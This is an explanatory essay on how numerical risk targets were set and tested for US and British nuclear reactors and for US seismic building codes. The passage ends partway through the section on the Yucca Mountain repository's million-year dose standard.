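The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group could not say whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk estimate as reliable.

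Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The accident revived interest in risk studies, because Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as serious dangers while the regulations focused on the largest pipe breaks. The ACRS asked the NRC to consider numerical goals, and the presidential commission on the accident told the agency to explain its safety philosophy more clearly.

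### Choosing one-tenth of one per cent

The proposals that followed differed widely. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested that a plant should raise the most exposed nearby person's yearly risk of death by less than one in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of one in 10,000, about the level of the risks people accept in daily life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. The ACRS estimated that pollution from coal power would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It also wanted to give extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once.

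The NRC published a draft policy in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years from 1983, and issued the final Safety Goal Policy Statement in 1986. According to its two general goals, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

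- For an average person within one mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

About five Americans in 10,000 were dying in accidents each year, and about two in 1,000 of cancer. The limits are therefore

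5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for prompt death

2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year for fatal cancer

or one in two million and one in 500,000.

The NRC chose the 0.1% figure by judgment. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. The NRC argued that at 0.1% people living near a plant would have no special reason for concern, but conceded that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. The choice of area was also a judgment. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Reducing the distance to ten miles made the objective harder to meet, because exposure would be heaviest close to the plant.

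Both numerical objectives limit the risk to an individual, so a plant next to a city faces the same limits as a remote one. Neither limits land contamination. NRC staff pointed out this gap in 1997, citing Chernobyl. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a majority of the ACRS supported exploring whether to change the framework, but the commissioners decided in 2013 to update only the agency's cost-benefit guidance.

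The NRC later wrote that the policy statement "was not a regulation". The commissioners said in 1990 that the sampled plants did better than the health objectives required, but that the uncertainties were still too large to turn the numbers into licensing requirements. They wanted staff to use the goals to judge the regulations in general. Advanced reactors are closer to an exception, because in 2020 the NRC endorsed an optional method for them that checks each design's total risk against both limits.

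### Core damage and early release

To compare a plant with the health objectives, analysts have to model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation, as well as the plant itself. The NRC therefore uses two subsidiary goals. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation (10⁻⁴ a year). A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year).

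If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years and gives the average person within a mile a one-in-20 chance of prompt death, that person's yearly risk is

10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

which is exactly the limit for prompt death. The release goal is strict enough as long as the chance of death is no higher than one in 20. In the same way, a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ meets the cancer limit if core damage gives the average person within ten miles no more than a one-in-50 chance of fatal cancer.

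The NRC history explains why the ACRS wanted separate limits on melting and on releases. Because of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, the committee doubted in 1980 that anyone could demonstrate, with very high confidence, a melt frequency much below 10⁻⁴. A plant that had to be safer than that therefore also needed a strong containment. The British cap on reliability claims for safety software rested on the same reasoning.

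The NRC found it hard to settle on these two measures. The 1986 policy left out the core damage figure and suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years, without defining the term. Staff spent years looking for a definition, then reported in 1993 that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The commissioners let them stop, and the large early release frequency replaced this limit in 1997. In 2001 the commissioners declined to add the two subsidiary goals to the policy statement, which has not changed since 1986. The NRC still uses both goals as benchmarks when a plant's owner asks to change the terms of its licence. If the plant is above either one, the NRC expects the owner to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it unchanged.

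### The British limits

Sir Frank Layfield, the inspector who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that British regulators explain what level of risk they considered tolerable. In response, the Health and Safety Executive published its limits in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992).

| Chance of death per year | Meaning | Justification |
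|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a worker should face | Similar to the most dangerous ordinary occupations |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should face from any large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than for workers, and close to the average risk of dying on the roads |
| 1 in 100,000 | The limit for the public near a new nuclear power station | Ten times stricter than the general limit |
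| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Similar to small everyday risks, such as those from gas and electricity at home |

Between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level, operators have to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

The American numbers and the British upper limits serve different purposes, although the American numbers look much stricter. A risk above the British limit is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, whereas the American figures are goals for plants in general. Below the limit, the British rule is more demanding, because the operator has to show why it should not do more, while in the United States the NRC has to justify requiring more once a plant provides adequate protection.

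Both countries justified their numbers by comparing them with risks that people already run. A weakness of this approach is that drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while people living near a reactor may have had no say. Britain partly allows for this by setting a lower limit for the public than for workers, but comparing risks cannot show that people have agreed to an additional one.

### Setting the estimates against the accident record

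The United States has about 94 operating power reactors. If each has a core damage frequency of exactly one in 10,000 a year, they will together run for 94 × 30 = 2,820 reactor-years over the next three decades. The chance of at least one core damage accident is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁸²⁰ ≈ 0.25

or about one in four. If every plant were ten times safer than the goal, the chance would fall to about 3%. Each plant can thus meet the goal while the country as a whole faces a substantial chance of an accident, though most such accidents should release far less radioactive material than Chernobyl did.

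Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. A core damage rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year would imply about two accidents over that time, but the actual number depends on how accidents are counted.

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 32% |
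| Reactors: one, one and three | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 5% |

The record is consistent with the estimated rate if each accident counts once, but counting each reactor separately suggests that the true rate is higher. However, the 5% assumes that the reactors failed independently, and a single tsunami disabled all three at Fukushima. Counting accidents is therefore a better test of the estimated rate, though counting reactors gives a better idea of how many cores have been lost. Three accidents are too few to fix the rate precisely, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. Including accidents in which less fuel melted, such as the one at Fermi 1, would raise the rate.

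The worldwide accident rate is an average over very different plants. Chernobyl's design had dangerous features that Western reactors lacked, and Fukushima stood on a coast prone to large tsunamis. Owners also changed their plants after each accident, so today's reactors may have a lower accident rate than past ones.

A plant's own record is even less informative. By the rule of three, 40 years without core damage shows only that the frequency is probably below about one in 13 a year. A plant ten times worse than the goal would have a 96% chance of 40 clean years, and a plant ten times better would have a 99.96% chance, so a clean record hardly helps to tell them apart. One accident does not refute a low estimate either, because an accident somewhere among hundreds of reactors is far less surprising than one at a reactor picked in advance. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had been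 in commercial operation for about three months. An accident that early would be very unlikely at a reactor picked in advance, but people single out this one because it had the accident.

### Criticisms of the risk estimates

A risk study can include only the accident sequences that analysts think of and can quantify. The 1983 policy left out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring the risk. The ACRS warned in 1987 that most methods assessed a plant's design but did little to assess how well its staff ran it. Fukushima showed how much an underestimated natural hazard could matter.

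The NRC's main reply is that it does not rely on the total. Defence in depth is there partly to cover causes that the analysts missed. In 2012, after Fukushima, the NRC ordered plants to have portable equipment for cooling their reactors if they lost all normal power. It justified the order as necessary for adequate protection and did not first have to show that the risk exceeded a numerical limit. The reply is a good reason to use the estimates alongside other evidence, but the totals still leave out any causes the analysts missed.

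A risk estimate that includes every component can still be far too low if it doesn't account for shared failures, in which one cause disables several components. Suppose each of two emergency generators fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500. If a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or a flood, both fail about one time in 430, nearly six times as often. Modern studies include shared failures, but analysts have to estimate that fraction from a small number of events.

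The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, objects that the published figures are less precise than they look. It cites older studies of the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same owner and the same Westinghouse design. Watts Bar originally appeared about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, but only twice as likely after recalculation. The group also reports that a backup system for shutting down General Electric reactors proved much less reliable in practice than estimated in the risk studies.

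Sister plants can have different risks if their sites or equipment differ, but a gap that fell from 13 to two on recalculation came largely from the analysis. The ACRS had accepted in 1980 that independent estimates of the same risk could differ significantly, but argued that regulators would still make more consistent decisions with risk studies than without them. That argument is persuasive when a study is used to find a plant's weakest points, since their ranking may be right even if the total is wrong. It is weaker when the NRC compares the total with 10⁻⁴ to decide which changes an owner may make, because an error as large as the one in the sister plants' estimates could put a plant on the wrong side of that threshold.

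### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. The order argued that the agency had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the costs. It required decisions on new reactors within 18 months and told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer. If analysts stopped counting harm from low doses, the calculated number of cancer deaths would fall even if the plants stayed the same. The order also cut the work of the ACRS to the minimum that the law requires and told it to concentrate on novel issues. That could save time on familiar designs, but it narrows the independent review that produced many of the ideas behind the safety goals. The law still requires adequate protection, because only Congress can change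 that requirement.

Britain is also revising its approach. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because regulators often made decisions out of proportion to the risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's view that the acceptable level of risk is a political decision, and it would make ministers answerable for the limit.

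The review also called for safety cases to become working documents for operators again, rather than paperwork for regulators. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, similarly describes the original purpose of safety cases as showing that decision-makers understand the risks. Regulators would still need to see the reasoning to check it.

The proposed change to the test for safety measures may matter most in practice. Operators would ask whether a measure is proportionate to the risk instead of whether its cost is grossly disproportionate, according to *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk* by Burges Salmon, a law firm that had proposed a nearly identical test. A measure that costs three times as much as the harm it would prevent could be compulsory under the old test and optional under the new one. Fingleton says that the reforms are not meant to weaken safety and expects safety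 to improve as resources move to where they are most effective. That could happen, but the new test does not by itself require operators to spend the savings on safety. The UK government has accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in principle, and Nuclear Engineering International's *A catalyst for change* reports that it plans to implement them by the end of 2027.

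## Seismic building codes: choosing an acceptable chance of collapse

Few buildings ever experience the earthquake they were designed for, so the committees that write US seismic rules rely on a risk target. Across most of the country, the target for an ordinary new building is about a 1% chance of collapsing in an earthquake over 50 years. This number is used to make the maps from which engineers work out how strong a building must be, whereas reactor regulators mostly kept their numerical goals out of licensing rules.

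The Building Seismic Safety Council, a federally funded volunteer body, recommends the rules, and the Geological Survey (USGS) calculates the maps. The American Society of Civil Engineers writes both into its standard, ASCE 7. The International Building Code adopts the standard, and states and cities enact the code. *2020 NEHRP Training Materials CH 1 Introduction* (Lizundia, 2021) quotes the council's stated aim as "reasonable assurance of seismic performance", which is almost the wording of reactor law. The council's committee for the 2026 edition of the rules has 28 voting members. *Mitigate seismic risk through earthquake resistant buildings* (Carter and Yuan) lists engineers, researchers, officials, building owners and the construction materials industries among those taking part, so some of them have money at stake.

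### Return periods, hazard curves and fragility

Suppose that shaking of a certain strength has a yearly probability *p* at some site. Its return period is 1/*p* years, and the chance of at least one occurrence in 50 years is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

A 10% chance in 50 years corresponds to a return period of 475 years, and a 2% chance to 2,475 years. The term "return period" wrongly suggests that the shaking recurs at regular intervals. Shaking with a 475-year return period has a 63% chance of occurring in any 475 years, and it could occur twice in a decade.

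A hazard curve gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. To calculate it, seismologists list the nearby faults and other earthquake sources and estimate how often each produces earthquakes of each size. They then use equations fitted to past recordings to estimate how strongly each earthquake would shake the site, and add up the probabilities. They usually measure strength in multiples of gravity (*g*) as spectral acceleration, the greatest acceleration of a simple structure that sways at a given rate.

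Recorded shaking varies widely around the equations' predictions. The Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) plots recordings from earthquakes of about magnitude 7. At 10 km from the fault, peak ground acceleration ranged from 0.15*g* to 1.0*g*.

Engineers estimate fragility, the probability that a structure fails at a given level of shaking, mainly from computer models. They run a model building through many recorded earthquakes, scaling each one up until the building collapses. The level at which it collapses varies, partly because two earthquakes with the same spectral acceleration can shake a building differently and partly because the quality of construction is uncertain. Engineers usually describe this variation using a lognormal distribution with median *m* and spread *b*.

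### From 475 years to 2,475

In 1971 the San Fernando earthquake damaged many modern California buildings that complied with the code. The National Science Foundation then paid for a new set of model rules, known as ATC 3-06. ATC 3-06 set the design level at shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. This figure was based largely on how often large earthquakes were thought to occur in the western states.

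That choice suited California better than the East. Near an active fault, several large earthquakes may occur in 500 years, so the 475-year shaking is already severe for that fault's earthquakes. In the central and eastern states, a disastrous earthquake may be too rare to affect the 475-year figure much. The 1988 earthquake in Armenia killed at least 25,000 people and showed what a rare but foreseeable earthquake could do to a city whose buildings were not ready for it. American engineers worried about a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes near New Madrid, Missouri, or the 1886 earthquake in Charleston, South Carolina.

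In the 1990s, a group of more than 30 engineers and scientists called Project 97 reconsidered the maps. Seismologists told the group that the maps would need a return period of more than 2,000 years to account for a repeat of the New Madrid earthquakes. Western engineers replied that the 2,000-year shaking near their faults was so strong that designing for it was neither reasonable nor affordable. The group wanted one return period for the whole country, for fairness and convenience. It chose the level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which corresponds to a return period of about 2,500 years. It called this level the "maximum considered earthquake", although the term describes shaking rather than an earthquake, and stronger shaking is possible. The group capped the mapped values near the most active faults.

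Engineers would then design for two-thirds of the mapped shaking. Project 97 justified this fraction by the belief that buildings designed under the existing code could survive shaking about 1.5 times stronger than the design level with little risk of collapse. The fraction also kept design forces in much of coastal California close to what they had been, even though the stated goal had changed from protecting life in 475-year shaking to preventing collapse in much rarer shaking.

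### How the committees arrived at 1%

Some southeastern cities refused to adopt the new maps, which set their design shaking at levels comparable to California's even though damaging earthquakes were much rarer in the Southeast. In response, a second group, Project 07, replaced the uniform chance of strong shaking with a uniform chance of collapse, a change that required two numbers.

The first was the probability of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake. Engineers on a related project had modelled several types of building that met the code and treated a probability below 10% as acceptably low. Project 07 assumed a probability of 10%.

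In *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007) proposed 1% as the acceptable chance of collapse in 50 years. They chose it mainly because buildings designed to the existing maps already had an average risk of roughly 1% in the western states, outside the capped areas, and partly because it was a round number. Project 07 adopted the figure, and it was added to ASCE 7 in 2010.

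So the target describes existing western practice, as calculated by a particular method, and extends it to the rest of the country. Nobody derived it from the costs of stronger buildings or from what occupants would accept. An opinion article in STRUCTURE magazine, *Thoughts on Building Seismic Performance Objectives*, asks whether the 10% figure is a sensible target or simply "a product of our engineering culture", and says a proper answer would need the public's views.

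Fitting the target to existing practice keeps a consistent error in the models from changing how strong buildings are. If the models make every building look, say, three times as likely to collapse as it really is, the error affects both the 1% target and the designs that engineers check against it. The resulting buildings will be about as strong as western buildings were before, whatever the true risk. Because the 1% may contain such an error, it is a poor figure to quote to a tenant who wants to know the actual danger. Bonneville and Yuan, in *The 2020 NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions*, report that many engineers who work on the code believe that both 1% and 10% overstate the risk in properly designed buildings.

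### Calculating the risk

The yearly chance of collapse depends on both curves. A building whose capacity is *a* collapses when the shaking exceeds *a*, which happens with yearly probability *H*(*a*). Since the capacity is uncertain, engineers average *H*(*a*) over all its possible values, weighting each by its probability density *f*(*a*). They call this the risk integral:

λ = ∫ *H*(*a*) *f*(*a*) d*a*

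The integral has a simple solution if the hazard curve follows a power law, *H*(*a*) = *k a*⁻ⁿ, where *n* is its steepness, and the capacity is lognormal. The logarithm of the capacity is then ln *m* + *bZ*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The average of *a*⁻ⁿ is *m*⁻ⁿ exp(*n*²*b*²/2), which gives

λ = *H*(*m*) exp(*n*²*b*²/2)

The exponential factor is greater than one, so for a given median strength, uncertainty about a building's strength raises the risk. The building may be weak enough to fail in fairly common shaking, and the chance that it is unexpectedly strong does not fully offset that added risk.

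ASCE 7 specifies a spread of 0.6 and a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the median capacity is exp(1.28 × 0.6) = 2.16 times the mapped shaking. The results below are for two steepnesses and assume that the mapped shaking has a return period of 2,475 years.

| | *n* = 2 | *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
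| Yearly chance of shaking above the median capacity, *H*(*m*) | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Factor for uncertain capacity, exp(*n*²*b*²/2) | 2.05 | 5.05 |
| Yearly chance of collapse | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance of collapse in 50 years | 0.9% | 1.0% |

A collapse risk of 1% in 50 years is a yearly chance of about one in 5,000. This result depends heavily on the assumption that a building has a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking. If the true chance were 5%, the 50-year risk would fall to between 0.5% and 0.6%.

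The code sets stricter limits for buildings whose failure would do more harm. The collapse probabilities in the second column below come from the commentary to the 2010 edition, and the values in the third column come from the same formula.

| Type of building | Chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake | Approximate chance of collapse in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 0.9–1.0% |
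| Higher consequence, such as schools | 6% | 0.6% |
| Essential, such as hospitals and fire stations | 3% | 0.3–0.4% |

A hospital can remain standing after an earthquake and still be unable to operate. The council's 2020 provisions therefore add a target for essential buildings of no more than a 10% chance of losing their function in design-level shaking. Other buildings have no such target, although Congress asked in 2018 for options on how quickly people should be able to use buildings again.

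### How the maps changed

Luco and colleagues compared two sites with nearly the same mapped shaking under the old rule. At both, the shaking had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, but the collapse risks differed.

| | San Francisco Bay Area | Memphis area |
|---|---|---|
| Old mapped shaking | 1.38*g* | 1.29*g* |
| Chance of collapse in 50 years under the old map | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Mapped shaking needed for a 1% chance | 1.44*g* | 1.04*g* |
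| Change | +4% | −19% |

The difference comes from the shapes of the hazard curves. Shaking somewhat weaker than the mapped level is much more common in the Bay Area than in Memphis, so a building that is weaker than intended has more chances to fail there. The power-law formula cannot reproduce the Memphis result, because real hazard curves bend downwards at strong shaking. With a 10% chance of collapse at 2,475-year shaking, the formula never gives a 50-year collapse risk below about 0.9%, whatever the steepness and spread. USGS integrates the real curves numerically.

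The new target reduced the mapped values by up to about 30% near New Madrid, near Charleston and on the Oregon coast, and changed them by less than 15% nearly everywhere else. Luco and colleagues used a spread of 0.8 and found that anything from 0.6 to 1.0 gave similar maps. *Development of Risk-Targeted Earthquake Ground Motions for use in ASCE 7* (Luco, 2011) gives the effect on design values for short, stiff buildings. The average fell by 19% in the central and eastern cities he compared and rose by 5% in southern California and 8% in northern California, though improved models of ground shaking also contributed to these changes.

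The southeastern cities got the lower design forces they had wanted. Whether they were right to want them depends on how one measures protection. A uniform collapse risk protects people equally over a lifetime. But if the New Madrid earthquakes were repeated, there would be about a 30% chance that shaking in Memphis exceeded even the old 2,475-year level. Such earthquakes are rare, but they could make many buildings in the city collapse at once.

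### The caps near California's faults

Project 97's caps remained in place after the change to a collapse target. Where the calculated shaking is very high, the map instead uses a lower figure, the 84th percentile of the shaking expected from one large earthquake on a nearby fault. If that earthquake happened, there would be a 16% chance of shaking above the cap.

If a fault produces a large earthquake every 250 years, one in ten of those earthquakes would exceed the 2,500-year level of shaking. Members of Project 97 thought it unreasonable to design for that level. They suspected that the extreme values reflected crude equations rather than real ground motion. Newer equations include more factors, but considerable scatter remains. Another reason for the caps, according to the original commentary, was that they kept California's level of protection close to that of the 1994 rules.

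The caps raise the calculated risk of collapse in some of the most dangerous places. Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017), in *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*, found that 11 to 12 million people lived in the capped areas. Collapse risks there were generally 2–3% in 50 years, but reached 9.5% near parts of the San Andreas fault, where the mapped shaking had a return period as short as 181 years. They proposed replacing the caps with a risk target that explicitly rises with the hazard, to about 3% at most. This would change the mapped values by no more than 20% for more than 90% of the people in the capped areas. At the Los Angeles site they checked, the value would fall from 2.0*g* to 1.7*g*, while in San Jose it would rise from 1.5*g* to 1.9*g*.

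A third review, Project 17, considered this idea and a proposal to raise the target to about 1.5% everywhere and drop the caps. Seismologists now thought that large earthquakes at New Madrid and Charleston happened about every 500 years, so the long return period seemed less necessary. The committee rejected the uniform 1.5% because it would lower the mapped shaking too far in some eastern cities. In Charleston and New York, the earthquake that contributes most to the hazard would have had about an even chance of producing shaking above the new level for short buildings.

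At a workshop in 2017, participants voted 32 to 14 to remove the caps, with 16 not voting. But they also voted 26 to 21 against a major change in the mapped values, which would be a consequence of removing the caps. The committee kept the caps. According to the Building Seismic Safety Council, the committee was unwilling to specify higher risk targets near active faults and preferred to leave the risk there as "an essentially uncontrolled outcome of a magnitude selection process".

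Californians near a fault face more frequent earthquakes, and someone who lives there for 50 years bears the total risk. That weakens one defense of the caps, which is that these residents are well protected in any single earthquake. Their chance of shaking beyond the mapped level is then 16%, lower than at most sites elsewhere. The committee's reason for refusing a graded target is weaker still, because the higher risk exists whether or not the rules state it. If the rules stated a target of 3%, Californians could at least argue about whether it was too high.

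### The current edition and its successor

The current edition, ASCE 7-22, keeps the 1% target and the caps. The caps needed a new definition because the newer model of California's faults allows several to rupture together and no longer assigns each fault a characteristic earthquake. Engineers now identify the earthquakes that contribute most to the hazard at a site and take the strongest 84th-percentile shaking among them. The results were similar to the old ones at most of the capped sites USGS tested. A timeline from the Building Seismic Safety Council (2021) shows the California codes based on this edition in effect from January 2026 to December 2031.

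The 1.5% proposal has since returned. Mazzoni (2025), in *USGS-ground-motions Interactive Maps*, prepared maps for the ASCE 7 seismic subcommittee showing the effect of raising the target to 1.5% and removing the caps. In the power-law formula, design shaking is proportional to (1/risk)^(1/*n*), so raising the target from 1% to 1.5% would lower it by about 18% where *n* = 2 and 13% where *n* = 3. But removing the caps would raise design values for many short buildings near the San Andreas fault. If the proposal succeeds, it would probably take effect through the 2028 edition, which is expected to start from the council's 2026 provisions.

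### Testing the hazard maps

USGS revises its maps every few years, and the values at some places have gone up, then down, then up again, usually by less than 20%. Engineers find this exasperating. Because the earthquake hazard has not changed between revisions, these swings show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

A direct test would count how often real shaking exceeds the mapped level. Suppose seismologists watch 100 widely separated sites for 25 years. If the map is right, they should expect about one exceedance of the 2,475-year shaking level, with a 36% chance of seeing none. If the true rate were twice as high, the chance of seeing none would still be 13%. Adding more sites helps less as they get closer together, because a single earthquake can shake thousands of neighbouring sites and their records are then not independent.

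In 2011 and 2012, Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu argued that hazard maps often fail. The earthquakes in Wenchuan in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Tohoku in 2011 had struck places that maps showed as relatively safe. Japanese officials had expected earthquakes of about magnitude 8 off Tohoku, but the 2011 earthquake was magnitude 9. Stein, Geller and Liu blamed records too short to show where large earthquakes occur, and parameters that mapmakers chose to fit their preconceptions. They wanted mapmakers to publish their uncertainties and test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere.

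Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda replied that the critics had misunderstood probabilistic maps. If a map gives a 10% chance of shaking stronger than the mapped level, stronger shaking is expected in some places, and singling out those places after a disaster proves little about the map. They also argued that a wrong estimate of the largest possible earthquake is a fault in the inputs, not in the method. The first argument is sound, and it applies equally to judging reactor safety by Three Mile Island. The second is less helpful to engineers, because the map they have to use depends on those inputs.

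Edward Brooks, Stein and Bruce Spencer carried out the proposed comparison in 2016, using 510 years of shaking in Japan. The official maps did worse than a uniform map and randomly shuffled maps when judged by how many sites had shaking above the predicted level, but better when judged by how close the predicted shaking was to the strongest observed. A map can therefore be useful for deciding which places need stronger buildings even if its stated probabilities are wrong, but the 1% collapse target relies on those probabilities.

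Precariously balanced rocks provide evidence over much longer periods. James Brune and others have studied boulders in California and Nevada that strong shaking would have toppled. If a rock has been fragile for 10,000 years, a version of the rule of three suggests that shaking strong enough to topple it occurs less than about once every 3,300 years. Anna Rood and colleagues (2020) used such rocks near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California to reject hazard estimates that implied the rocks should already have fallen. This lowered the average estimate of the shaking expected about once every 10,000 years by 27% and roughly halved its uncertainty.

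Fragile rocks still standing near the San Andreas fault give some support to the engineers who doubted the extreme values there. But researchers look for rocks that are still standing, which favours places that happened to escape strong shaking. They also have to estimate when each rock became fragile. And the rocks sit on hard ground, while many buildings stand on soft soil that amplifies shaking.

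### Testing the collapse estimates

The 10% chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake should be easier to check than the 50-year risk, because one severe earthquake tests many buildings at once. By the rule of three, if about 30 independent buildings all survived that level of shaking, this would show that the probability is below 10%. Buildings in one city are not fully independent, since they share designers, methods and the same earthquake, but the numbers needed are attainable.

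American evidence is limited. USGS's *Engineering and Risk Research* cites large earthquakes of the past four decades as evidence that strict codes and better enforcement have substantially reduced the risk of death. The council's rules also let engineers design some short, regular buildings for lower forces because, as STRUCTURE magazine's *ASCE 7-16 Revised Capping Provision for Short Period Regular Structures* explains, such buildings did well in past California earthquakes. But few recent American earthquakes have produced severe shaking, so a building's good record mostly comes from shaking weaker than the level in question.

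Chile's magnitude 8.8 earthquake in 2010 was a harder test. Chilean engineers counted about four collapses among nearly 10,000 buildings of three or more storeys built since 1985. Even if only one in 20 of those buildings had been shaken at the American mapped level, a 10% collapse rate would have meant about 50 collapses. The low count fits the view that 10% is too pessimistic for well-built structures, though Chilean apartment blocks typically have far more concrete walls than American ones.

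The February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, shook the city centre harder than the design level for ordinary buildings. Most modern buildings stood, but the collapse of one 1980s office block caused 115 of the 185 deaths. A royal commission found that the block's design had not met the standards of the time. Thousands of buildings collapsed in Turkey in 2023. Many were old or badly built, but some were recent, and in places the shaking exceeded the 2,475-year level in the Turkish code. The American fragility estimates allow somewhat for variable workmanship, but they assume that engineers designed the building to the code. The 1% figure may therefore be too low for an occupant who does not know whether their building meets that assumption, even if it overstates the risk for the building as designed.

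## Yucca Mountain: a safety standard for one million years

In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as a site for the country's spent reactor fuel and high-level waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would limit how much radiation the repository could expose people to. The department would have to show that it could meet the limits, and the NRC would decide whether it had. EPA's limits at first applied for 10,000 years. Since 2008 they have applied for one million years, more than three times as long as modern humans have existed.

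### Where 10,000 years came from

EPA's 1985 general rule for repositories capped the radioactivity that could escape over 10,000 years. For a repository holding 100,000 metric tons of waste, the cap was an amount expected to cause no more than 1,000 fatal cancers. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) explains that 1,000 years was too short a period for comparing sites, because every generic site the agency analysed held its waste about equally well for that long. Groundwater moved slowly, and the containers were still working. The agency thought forecasts beyond 10,000 years were too uncertain to regulate by.

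The 1985 rule also limited the dose to any individual, but only for 1,000 years. A federal appeals court sent this limit back to the agency in 1987, partly because EPA had not explained why the period was so short, and in 1993 EPA extended the period to 10,000 years. By then Congress had exempted Yucca Mountain from the general rule. A 1992 law required EPA to commission a study from the National Academy of Sciences and to issue separate standards for the site "based upon and consistent with" the study's findings.

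### The academy and the court

The academy's committee reported in 1995 that there was "no scientific basis" for ending the period at 10,000 years or at any other fixed time. It judged that the geology would change slowly enough to be forecast within bounds for about a million years, and that some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years. It therefore recommended testing compliance at the time of greatest risk. The committee declined to say how much risk was acceptable because it considered that a question of public policy. It conceded that choosing a period also involved policy.

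EPA kept the 10,000-year compliance period anyway. Its 2001 rule required the department to calculate doses up to the peak, but only for publication in an environmental impact statement. The agency argued that the climate would pass through several ice ages in a million years, that humans might evolve, and that nobody had a basis for deciding how much proof to require for such a forecast. It also cited the use of 10,000 years in many foreign programmes and in its own rule for wells that inject hazardous waste underground. The well rule was a weaker precedent than it seemed, because EPA had chosen its 10,000-year figure partly to match the repository rules.

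EPA's arguments are good reasons to distrust a dose calculated for the year 500,000, but they don't show that the dose would be small. The department's 2002 impact statement put the peak average dose at roughly 150 millirem a year, some 480,000 years after closure. An average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The peak was ten times the limit for the first 10,000 years, and the rule set no limit for the time of the peak.

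Nevada and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and in July 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 10,000-year period. The judges held that Congress had required EPA to follow the academy's findings and that EPA had departed from them. They did not rule that anyone could model a repository reliably for a million years. They added that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted for policy concerns. Some commenters on the replacement rule read this as permission to keep 10,000 years with a better explanation, but EPA decided to extend the period.

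### From 350 millirem to 100

| | 2001 rule | 2005 proposal | 2008 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose limit for the first 10,000 years | 15 millirem | 15 millirem | 15 millirem |
| Yearly dose limit from then to one million years | None | 350 millirem | 100 millirem |
| Figure compared with the later limit | None | Median of the calculated doses | Arithmetic mean of the calculated doses |

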